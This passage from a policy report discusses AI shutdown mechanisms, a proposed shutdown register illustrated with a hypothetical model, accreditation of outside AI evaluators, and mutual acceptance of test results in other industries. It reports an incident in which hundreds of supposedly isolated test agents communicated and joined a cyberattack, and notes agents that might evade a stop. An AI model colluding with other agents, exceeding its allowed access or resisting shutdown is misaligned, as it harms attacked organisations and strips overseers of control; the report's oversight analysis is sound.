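| Stopping a training run | Halts the computing jobs | Use of copies saved earlier in training |
| Stopping internal use | Cuts off its staff and automated agents | Programs that an agent has already started on other computers |
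| Withdrawing a hosted service | Stops answering customers' requests | Internal use, and copies that cloud companies host |
| Recalling released weights | Deletes its own files and asks others to delete theirs | Every copy whose holder ignores the request |

A developer can do the first three because it controls the computers or has a contract with the company that does. Agents are harder to stop because they can act on other people's systems. One commercial product, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), blocks the credentials that an agent needs to reach its goal.

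Recall doesn't work once copies have spread. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model offline and copy it. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 people still have it, and any of them can upload it again. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence as a partial remedy. But Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips, and that current versions need hardening against tampering. Chips already sold without it could still run the old copies.

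### What law and pledges require

The EU's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or emergency medical triage. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A triage program, for example, might have to pass waiting patients to staff before it stops. The underlying model keeps running for other users when one hospital stops its system. Lawmakers have postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to ServisBOT, a software vendor.

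The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, as published by the Commission, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the clause concerns the market, it is unclear whether the Commission could use it to stop a training run or a model that a company uses only internally. The article also does not require developers to show in advance how quickly they could comply.

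California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a full shutdown capability before they began training. The shutdown would have had to cover training, as well as the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The bill would also have made developers publish a redacted safety protocol that described when they would order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which became law a year later, contains no shutdown requirement.

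Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have since proposed a federal AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a catastrophic incident, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

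Developers have made similar promises. In May 2024 several companies committed in writing not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, which news outlets described as a "kill switch", as in CNET's *Tech Giants Promise AI Safety, Including a 'Kill Switch'*. The Paris Call of November 2026 is more specific. In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, developers promise fail-safe ways to stop any model operations "within their control", including when the model is still in training or used only by their own staff. That wording leaves out weights that other people have downloaded. The Call also gives no international authority the power to order a stop, as Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* pointed out.

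As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no register of shutdown mechanisms, public or shared between governments. The repository planned under the Paris Call is for evaluation material. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) offers a reason to build a register before anyone needs it. It examines the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattacks and COVID-19, and concludes that governance created in response to a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions and monitoring. It recommends that governments prepare shutdown protocols, agreed triggers and diplomatic back-channels in advance.

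### What to borrow from existing registers

The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* is a useful precedent for deciding who may see which entries in a register. Providers register high-risk systems, and public authorities register their use of them. Most entries are public, but only supervisory authorities can see some security-related ones. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are registered in national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The fields listed in Statewatch's *Annex II* include the member states where a system is available, which a shutdown register would also need. However, the database covers finished systems, not general-purpose models, and its website is labelled "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept".

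China requires companies to file details of some recommendation algorithms, but the items listed in the rules do not include a way to stop the algorithm. The rules, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must file within ten working days of launching the service, reporting the type of service and algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The authorities publish part of the filing. Companies have ten working days to report a change and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

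*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers for frontier models. Developers would register each model before release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered, so a developer that did not register would lose customers as well as risk a fine. The paper's summary list of fields covers training, security, evaluations and monitoring after release, but not shutdown. It also describes older registers with features worth copying. A company register names an agent who can accept legal papers on the firm's behalf, and in the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspectors check what laboratories have reported.

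A shutdown register would need faster deadlines than any of these. Developers should register a model before internal use begins, because their staff and agents may use it for months before release. They should also report a new telephone number or data centre the same day.

### A sample entry

Suppose the developer of Alder 2, the hypothetical model released in March 2027, files this entry in May:

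| Field | Entry for Alder 2 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Training, internal use and the hosted service, for all versions; weights not released |
| Who may order a stop | The developer's duty security lead, without further approval; legal orders go to named agents in Ottawa, Brussels and Tokyo |
| Who carries it out | The developer's engineers in the United States; a cloud company's staff in Ireland and Japan |
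| Hosting locations | United States (70% of requests), Ireland (20%), Japan (10%) |
| Measured time from alert to stop | 36 minutes in the United States, 44 in Ireland, 95 in Japan |
| Last drill | 14 May 2027, at night, on spare servers in all three countries |
| Dependent services | 47, six of them without a fallback, including a hospital booking system in Ontario |
| Conditions for restart | A written explanation of the cause, a test of the repair, and notice to every regulator with access to the entry |
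| 24-hour contact | A telephone number, a backup and a way to confirm who is calling |

The times include 30 minutes to verify the alert and decide what to do. Without them, the American figure would be six minutes, which is how long the switch takes but understates how long a shutdown would take in an emergency. The allowance is realistic. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is legitimate. The entry should also list each location separately, because the average time for Alder 2, weighted by requests, is about 44 minutes, which hides the much longer delay in Japan.

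Now suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the Canadian regulator learns that agents running on Alder 2 are attacking a water company in Manitoba. The requests are going through the Irish servers. With a register, the official on duty can call someone who can reach the duty security lead at once, rather than perhaps having to start with the developer's press office.

The official can also see that a stop in Ireland will take about 44 minutes, so the water company should disconnect its own systems in the meantime. If the attacker could switch to servers in another country, the official should ask for a stop in all three countries and plan for 95 minutes. The hospital in Ontario needs a warning before its booking system fails. The restart conditions matter because Canada will want to know what the developer has fixed before Alder 2 comes back.

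Some entries will be less reliable than they look, because the named person may have the authority to stop a profitable service but not dare to use it. *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk by a co-author of the registry proposal, cites a columnist's view that OpenAI's non-profit board had been a kind of off switch but turned out to be a "paper tiger" with billions of dollars on the other side. A regulator could ask when the duty lead last stopped something without permission and what happened to that person afterwards.

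### The Hugging Face breach

A register of shutdown methods does little when nobody knows which model to stop, as the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely source and move to contain them until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

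OpenAI therefore took about nine days from the start of the attack to identify the agents. Suppose it would then have taken six hours to find the right people and stop everything, and a register would have cut that to one. The total would have fallen from 222 hours to 217, or by about 2%. If OpenAI had noticed the attack after one hour, the same register would have cut the total from seven hours to two, or by 71%. Because a register only saves time after an attack is detected, it is most useful to regulators and developers who already have good monitoring.

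The 24-hour contacts might have helped a little with the search, because Hugging Face could have called each frontier developer and asked whether its agents were responsible. But OpenAI would still have had to search its logs, and a developer that believes its agents are isolated may say no in good faith. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report such incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but the attack lasted less than half that long.

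The breach also shows why an entry must cover internal use. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, so withdrawing ChatGPT from the public would not have stopped them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Stopping the one agent that Hugging Face noticed would have left hundreds running. For internal tests, the entry should therefore give the time needed to stop every agent in the environment and revoke its credentials.

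### Security, false alarms and foreign orders

A register that lists data centres, duty staff and hospitals without a fallback would help an attacker. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly warned that criminals might steal the shutdown switch itself, fake the order to use it or hold it for ransom. Regulators can reduce the risk from the register by publishing only the scope, the date of the last drill and the fact that a contact exists. Each country could keep the names of its own dependent services, as the EU's members do with critical infrastructure. The register should contain telephone numbers but never the shutdown controls, and staff should call back on a known number before they act. A leak would still do harm, but attackers can already find many data centres without one.

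False confidence is harder to prevent. Alder 2's drill used spare servers, so it did not show what would happen with millions of customers connected or with an agent that tried to avoid the stop. Regulators should treat the entry as a record of one successful drill on one night in May. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months. That would be a far more realistic drill and would take only ten minutes a year, but stopping every service at once could cause the harm that the drill is meant to prevent. Stopping one region at a time seems a better start. Even then, ten drills would take five years, and ten successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for ten failed attacks.

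Stopping a model can do damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers could bring down dependent systems from banking to food distribution. A false alarm could cause similar damage on a smaller scale. According to Goryachev, OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, which would remove the 30-minute check. If 49 of every 50 alerts are false, automatic shutdown interrupts the service needlessly 49 times for each time it stops a real problem half an hour sooner. That is worthwhile for an internal hacking test with no customers, but probably not for a service that hospitals use, unless they have a fallback or the developer can throttle the model first. The register could state which stops are automatic.

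The last dispute is about whose order counts. Canada may have good reason to stop Alder 2 in Ireland, but its order does not bind an Irish data centre, and the Commission's power concerns the EU market. Canada can serve an order on the developer's agent in Ottawa, and the developer may obey it everywhere to protect its Canadian business. If the developer refuses, Canada has to ask the authorities in Ireland, Japan and the United States to act, and one of those governments might want to keep the model running because its own agencies depend on it. Governments could record in the register which of them will act on a foreign request, under what law and within how many hours. This would not settle such a conflict, but if an entry were blank, Canada would at least know before the emergency that it needs another way to protect the water company.

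## Checking that a foreign evaluator is competent and independent

A Canadian official who reads a British report on Alder 2 can check the arithmetic and see which questions the testers left out, but will find it much harder to tell whether the testers were competent, or whether they went easy on the developer to keep their access. This is hardest to judge with a third-party evaluator, a tester that is neither the model's developer nor its regulator, because there may be no government vouching for its work. Regulators of ordinary goods have the same problem with every foreign laboratory and have built a system to deal with it.

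### How ordinary laboratories earn trust abroad

Suppose a German laboratory measures the lead in a batch of toys and sends its report to an authority in Kenya. The authority has never seen the laboratory, so it relies on a chain with four links:

1. **A competence standard.** ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a testing laboratory needs: impartiality, trained staff, suitable equipment, methods that it has shown to work, and records that would let someone repeat the test.
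2. **Accreditation.** This is formal confirmation by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a stated scope. The German accreditation body sends assessors to inspect the laboratory and watch its staff at work. The scope might be lead in paint, in which case it proves nothing about the laboratory's tests of electrical safety.
3. **Peer assessment.** Accreditation bodies from other countries examine the German body in turn. Regional groups do much of this work, and IAAC's *International recognition* explains that a group needs recognition from the global organisation before its members' accreditations count abroad.
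4. **A worldwide arrangement.** Accreditation bodies that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the British body's version of the principle: "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

A new organisation took over the fourth link this year. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certifiers, had each run a recognition arrangement since 2000. They voted in 2019 to form a single organisation and founded it in 2024, according to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had begun full operations on 1 January, with its own recognition arrangement. SAC, the Singaporean accreditation body, confirmed that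 its existing accreditations remain valid after the change.

The members of the arrangement are accreditation bodies, not governments, so a regulator can still reject an accredited report unless its own law requires it to accept the report. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory like the German one traces its measurements back to a recognised reference, as a shop's scales trace back to the kilogram. AI evaluators have no equivalent reference for hacking skill. An assessor can confirm that an evaluator keeps good logs and trains its staff, but has less evidence for judging whether its scores are right.

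### Sending every laboratory the same sample

Proficiency testing fills part of that gap. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories, which measure it without conferring. The organiser compares the results and asks any laboratory with an outlying result to find out what went wrong. The Network's 2024 pilot, in which Singapore's maths score turned out to be too low, worked much like an informal proficiency test.

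Suppose seven institutes run the same 200 hacking tasks on the same model. The usual measure of how far a result strays is the *z*-score:

*z* = (institute's score − assigned value) / σ

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, here the median score of 60%. Before the round begins, the organiser sets σ, the amount of variation it regards as normal, which here is 4 percentage points. By convention, a *z*-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction should be investigated.

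| Institute | Score | *z* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 0.25 | Satisfactory |
| B | 58% | −0.50 | Satisfactory |
| C | 63% | 0.75 | Satisfactory |
| D | 57% | −0.75 | Satisfactory |
| E | 60% | 0.00 | Satisfactory |
| F | 46% | −3.50 | Investigate |
| G | 69% | 2.25 | Warning |

Institute F might discover that its time limit was cutting the model off. But if the organiser had used the ordinary mean and standard deviation of these seven scores (59.1 and 7.0), F's *z*-score would have been about −1.9 and F would have passed, because its own bad result would have widened the range that counted as normal. The organiser should therefore fix σ in advance.

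Institute G is a more awkward case. A chemist who finds too much lead is as wrong as one who finds too little, but G may simply have been better than the others at getting the model to perform. If so, G is right and the median is too low. All seven could also share a flawed tool and agree on a wrong answer, with perfect *z*-scores. An AI version of proficiency testing therefore needs a sample whose true properties the organiser knows independently:

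- a frozen model, with identical files on identical hardware for every institute
- planted behaviours, such as a hacking skill that the model shows only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, so that the organiser knows what a good team should find
- a twin without the planted behaviours, to catch teams that report problems that aren't there
- an organiser that none of the participants controls
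- new planted behaviours for each round, because the old ones will leak

The frozen model would probably need to have open weights, since a frontier developer is unlikely to give its best model to seven institutes. A good result would then show an evaluator's skill on a weaker model than the ones regulators worry about. It might also overstate that skill, for the same reason that finding planted weaknesses might overstate a red team's skill.

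### Who the evaluators are

Besides the government institutes, evaluators include non-profits such as METR and SecureBio (which tests models' knowledge of biology) and companies ranging from specialist red-teaming firms to large consultancies. Speaking to NPR around the end of September 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimated that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide.

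Many countries would struggle to vet foreign evaluators. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. These countries have the most to gain from an accreditation system run by someone else.

The evaluators NPR interviewed worried most about having too little time and bargaining power. SecureBio, a non-profit, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, also a non-profit, said outside evaluators often get only 10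 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change that.

Independence is also a matter of degree. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture already had a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

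A regulator that rejected everyone with such ties might have no evaluators left. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise have usually crossed paths during their careers. METR's disclosures are more useful than a bare claim of independence because a foreign reader can decide which ties matter. The Accenture arrangement worries me more than shared office space would, since the firm has revenue at stake.

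### What the new rules guarantee

Legislators have begun to write rules for AI auditors, and the rules differ on who vets the auditor, who pays and what the auditor is entitled to see.

| Rules | Who qualifies the evaluator | Who pays | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | A state agency designates those that apply | The company under assessment may pay, at market rates | None |
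| California, AB 1405 | Auditors register; the state does not endorse them | Reasonable payment allowed | None, but auditors must report gaps |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer chooses, under criteria in the law | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary |
| EU code | The developer chooses, under criteria in the code | Left to the parties | Adequate access, as a voluntary commitment |
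| White House accord | Apparently the companies | Apparently left to the companies | None that a court could enforce |

California's two laws date from 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider their technical staff, their methods for assessing risk and their independence, and it must have a procedure for suspending them. Their payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Where practicable, the agency must accept audits prepared under substantially similar requirements if they also meet its own requirements. This clause could help foreign evaluators because it doesn't exclude other countries, though it doesn't mention them.

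AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work, or assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at the same company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit. A foreign regulator should treat a registration number as proof only of disclosure, since the state does not test the auditor's skill.

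From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other US state requires, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and may restrict their notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

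The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its own safety framework. This does not necessarily involve testing a model. For Alder 2, the audit could confirm that the developer ran the hacking test it described, without establishing whether the test was any good. The developer also picks the auditor each year, so an auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even though its fee is fixed.

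Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to using qualified outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they search early and find nobody suitable. The code is voluntary, and NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as a recommendation. In the even looser White House accord, signed in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

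### Seven checks for a receiving regulator

None of these schemes fully establishes that an evaluator is competent and independent, so a receiving regulator needs its own checks. It makes sense to start with those that can rule out a report with the least effort. Here the Canadian regulator applies these checks to the British team that tested Alder 2's ability to break into web applications.

1. **Scope.** Does the team's accreditation, designation or experience cover this kind of test? Experience of auditing hiring software for bias would not be enough.
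2. **Staff.** Who did the work, and what have they done before? The regulator should ask about the people on this test, since a famous institute can assign beginners.
3. **Methods.** Did the team write down its procedure and check that it works, for example on a model with planted behaviours?
4. **Access obtained.** The British team had about three weeks with the filters off. That is less than the 20 business days in AEF-1 but far more than SecureBio had with Astra.
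5. **Funding.** The developer paid nothing. One tester worked there until 2025, more than a year before the test, so California's 12-month rule would not exclude that person.
6. **Right to publish.** Could the developer have blocked or edited the report?
7. **Record.** How did the team do in proficiency tests, and did later work confirm its earlier findings?

The evaluator's right to publish deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose Alder 2 has a serious weakness that a good team finds 60% of the time. If one team tests it and always publishes, there is a 40% chance of a falsely reassuring report. If the developer hires three such teams and can suppress any report it dislikes, the chance that it has at least one clean report to publish rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³), assuming the teams work independently. This can happen even if every team is honest. The regulator should therefore ask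 the developer how many outside evaluations it commissioned, and ask the team about its contract.

### Is it too early to accredit evaluators?

Industry groups think legislators are moving too fast. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective" conclusions without established national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Business Software Alliance told California's legislature that the field lacked audit standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. Accreditation could also give evaluators a reason to keep using outdated benchmarks that they have paid to have approved, and smaller evaluators may be unable to afford the process.

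The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. A committee analysis of AB 1405, which CalMatters reproduces, similarly cited firms that audit hiring tools under a New York City law. These replies are weak for frontier models, because auditing accounts or hiring tools doesn't teach anyone how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. A better point in the analysis is that developers' tests of their own systems are equally unregulated. Waiting for mature standards would leave regulators relying on those tests.

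The objection is much weaker against checks on independence. A regulator can establish who paid, who could block publication and where the testers used to work without knowing which benchmark is best. Competence is harder to separate from method. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own methods if it shows that they work, so accreditation need not tie laboratories to a fixed list of benchmarks. But showing that a method works requires something to compare it with, which is feasible for running a fixed test and scoring it correctly but not yet for predicting how a model will behave in the world. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

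Accreditation bodies could begin by accrediting evaluators only for automated tests, where they can check an evaluator's code, logs and proficiency scores. Each accreditation could expire after two years. For red-teaming and forecasts of real-world harm, regulators could require the disclosures and a track record but issue no certificate, since a foreign reader would probably overestimate what it showed.

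## How other industries accept foreign test results

Accreditation gives a regulator a reason to trust a foreign laboratory but does not oblige it to use the laboratory's results. For chemicals, electrical goods and computer security products, governments and certifiers have also promised to accept foreign results. The best evidence of savings comes from chemicals. The scheme for computer security products, which are the most like AI models, has had the most trouble.

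### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

In 1981 the OECD's member governments adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). According to the OECD, if a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical under the OECD's Test Guidelines and principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), authorities in the other participating countries must accept the data. By 2019 Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa were also full participants, although none of them is an OECD member.

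A Test Guideline describes how to run one test. A guideline for skin irritation, for example, specifies how much of a substance to put on the skin, for how long, and how to score the irritation. GLP covers how the laboratory works. It requires one named person to be responsible for each study, a plan to be in place before the study starts, separate staff to check the work, and the laboratory to keep its raw data. American regulators introduced rules of this kind in the late 1970s after they found that some laboratories, notably Industrial Bio-Test, had invented results.

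Each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory and audits some of their studies. Inspectors from other participating countries visit to check that it does this properly. A pesticide study might cross borders like this:

1. A Japanese manufacturer hires an Indian laboratory to feed the pesticide to rats for 90 days.
2. The laboratory follows the guideline, and the person responsible for the study signs the report.
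3. The manufacturer submits the report to the Canadian authority.
4. The Canadian authority checks that the study followed the guideline and that India inspects the laboratory. If something looks wrong, it can ask India to audit the study.
5. It then uses the data in its own assessment of the pesticide.

Canada cannot make a pesticide manufacturer repeat a rat study solely because it was done in India. It can still reject a study that broke the rules, ask for a different test or ban the pesticide.

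Countries can use the same test data and still reach different decisions because a substance affects rats in the same way everywhere, while people's exposure to it differs. If the highest harmless dose in a rat study is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, regulators might divide by 100 for safety and set a limit of 0.1. A country where people would take in 0.02 could approve the pesticide. A country that sprays more heavily, where people would take in 0.15, could restrict it.

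The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its chemicals programme, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) is the main part, saves governments and industry about €309.5 million a year. The estimate draws on surveys from 2018 and treats participating countries as a few large regional markets.

| Source of saving | How the OECD calculated it | € million a year |
|---|---|---|
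| No repeat tests of new pesticides | 11 pesticides × €21.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 35% of data otherwise rejected | 206.9 |
| No repeat tests of new biocides, such as disinfectants | 14 substances × €5 million × 2.5 further regions × 35% | 61.3 |
| Fewer tests of new industrial chemicals | 332 chemicals, two further regions, 30% otherwise rejected; includes computer predictions that replace some tests | 44.7 |
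| Fewer tests of existing chemicals | About €43,000 × 3 regions × 6 foreign assessments used | 0.8 |
| Shared government reviews of pesticides | A foreign review saves about half of the 1.95 person-years that a new one takes | 2.2 |
| Common format for pesticide applications | A second application costs 30% of the first, instead of 60% | 2.0 |
| Cost of running the programme | Staff, meetings and travel | −8.4 |
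| **Net saving** | | **309.5** |

The common format and shared reviews together account for only 1.3% of the savings before costs. Nearly all the rest comes from tests that companies did not have to repeat. The invented figures for AI at the start of this report showed a similar pattern, but the figures here are based on real prices.

The estimate's weak point is the share of foreign data that countries would reject without MAD. Nobody can observe that share, so the OECD asked companies, which benefit from the system. If the true share for pesticides were 10%, the saving on them would fall from €207 million to €59 million, and if countries repeated every test it would rise to €591 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative because countries would be unlikely to accept 65% of the data from tests that used somebody else's method, which is plausible. The growth in the estimate since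 the OECD's 2010 report, which put the savings at €177 million a year, deserves more caution because nearly half of it comes from counting biocides for the first time.

Using the same method, the OECD also estimates that companies test new industrial chemicals on about 25,000 animals a year instead of 58,000.

Governments still have to carry out a binding decision. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* gives peer pressure among OECD members much of the credit for their doing so. Some researchers raised a more serious criticism in the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They complained that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies because these followed GLP, and too little to university studies that found effects at lower doses. GLP helps inspectors catch laboratories that invent data, but it helps little if the agreed test looks for the wrong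 effect.

### Electrical goods: one test report and a list of exceptions

Makers of electrical goods use the CB scheme, named after the certification bodies that run it. It belongs to IECEE, the conformity assessment system of the international body that writes electrical standards. The scheme is based on an agreement among certifiers, not a treaty. IECEE (2019) describes it as a way to reach markets directly when authorities, retailers and buyers accept the certificate, which they are free to refuse.

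A Malaysian company that wants to sell an electric kettle in Britain, Australia and Japan would go through these steps, based on the procedure that the certifier Element describes:

1. The company applies to a national certification body and names its three markets.
2. The certification body chooses one of its approved laboratories. The company sends sample kettles, circuit diagrams, a list of components and the instruction manual.
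3. The laboratory tests the kettle against the common international standard. For example, it checks whether the kettle switches off safely after boiling dry and whether current can reach the user.
4. It also tests the declared national differences. Japan's mains supply is 100 volts, so the Japanese model needs a different heating element and its own tests. British plugs contain a fuse and Australian ones do not.
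5. The certification body reviews the report and issues a CB test certificate.
6. The company takes the certificate and the report to certifiers in the three countries. They check that the report covers their national differences, arrange any missing tests and grant their own safety marks.

The national differences make the scheme workable because a country can join before all its rules match the international standard. It has to declare the differences in advance, so a receiving certifier cannot raise new objections to a foreign product. According to Element, a company with a certificate typically needs further tests only for these differences or for other country-specific requirements. Intertek, another certifier, advises dealing with them in the first round of testing to avoid delays later. Only IECEE members can see the details of the differences, so a small manufacturer has to ask a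 certifier for them.

If the common tests take ten days and the tests for each country's differences take one day, five countries need 55 days of laboratory time when they test separately and 15 under the scheme. The percentage saved shrinks as the list of differences grows. With nine days of differences per country, the scheme would need 55 days instead of 95.

The certifiers and laboratories check each other. TÜV Rheinland says that teams of experts from member organisations audit every applicant on site, and it counts 52 member bodies and about 276 laboratories. Many of these organisations compete for the same customers, which gives them a good reason to notice sloppy work, but they may also be lenient with an organisation that will later inspect their own laboratories.

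According to NEMA, the American electrical manufacturers' association, certifiers issued 15,893 test certificates under the scheme in 1999 and 24,259 in 2001. These figures are old, and they measure use rather than savings, since some of the manufacturers might have sold in only one country without the scheme.

### Computer security: certificates for one version

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), government agencies recognise each other's certificates. This goes further than MAD, because the receiving country accepts a foreign body's conclusion as well as its data.

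Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process from a former evaluator's point of view. The vendor writes a Security Target, a document that states which part of the product the evaluation will cover and what security the vendor claims for it. An accredited laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's instructions, tests the claims and looks for weaknesses. A national agency then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The agency publishes the Security Target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's full technical report.

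The tests catch false claims. In one of Patel's examples, a vendor lists twelve ways its product can encrypt a connection, and the evaluator finds only nine.

#### Members that issue and members that accept

Of the arrangement's 36 members, CCRA's *Common Criteria* lists 18 that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, and 18 that only accept them, including Ethiopia, Indonesia and Ukraine. An Ethiopian ministry can rely on a German evaluation of a firewall without Ethiopia building its own laboratories. Before a country may issue certificates, existing members examine its agency and watch it handle a real evaluation. A member may decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would break its own law, and the arrangement does not require anyone to buy a certified product.

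Members can also switch from issuing certificates to only accepting them, as Britain did in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained, in a notice on CCRA's *News and Events* page, that evaluations of individual products were becoming less relevant to security as a whole and that few British customers or developers wanted them. New Zealand made the same change in 2021. For a country with little demand, accepting certificates is much cheaper than issuing them. If too many countries reason this way, every member will rely on the few that still run evaluations, and those evaluators' mistakes will affect more countries.

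#### Why the 2014 revision narrowed recognition

Evaluations traditionally had seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, each more thorough than the last. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. Since then they have recognised certificates fully only if the evaluation used a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. For all other products, members recognise only the checks up to EAL2 and those of the vendor's procedures for fixing flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by the German cybersecurity agency, BSI.

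A Swedish laboratory might evaluate a new kind of encrypted telephone to EAL4. If no collaborative profile covers the telephone, Canada is only obliged to recognise the evaluation up to EAL2. The vendor may then have to pay for a second evaluation, even though the Swedish laboratory has already done the more thorough checks.

The members made the change because they wanted results to be easier to compare. Two laboratories could both work to EAL4 and still choose different tests, whereas a profile specifies the tests for a given type of product. According to the CCRA (2012), every member agreed that profiles would make evaluations more repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. The CCRA's *Vision Statement* adds the aim of raising the security of ordinary commercial products without badly affecting their price or delaying their sale.

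*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), from the testing laboratory atsec, gave a blunter explanation. It said that some countries had apparently decided they could no longer trust each other's higher-level certificates. A later atsec post (2013) blamed vague requirements for the competence of agencies and laboratories, and weak procedures for overseeing them. The laboratory had a commercial interest in higher-level evaluations, but it also made a point that was easy to check, which was that almost a year after the members announced the plan, none of the 119 protection profiles on their website was collaborative.

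Profiles were eventually written, and by May 2017 one for network devices had reached its second version. Meanwhile, as atsec (2012) had predicted, governments that wanted to share the cost of evaluating unusual products could do so only up to EAL2. The members had originally committed to more than they trusted each other to deliver, and they took years to develop the common tests that justified a narrower commitment.

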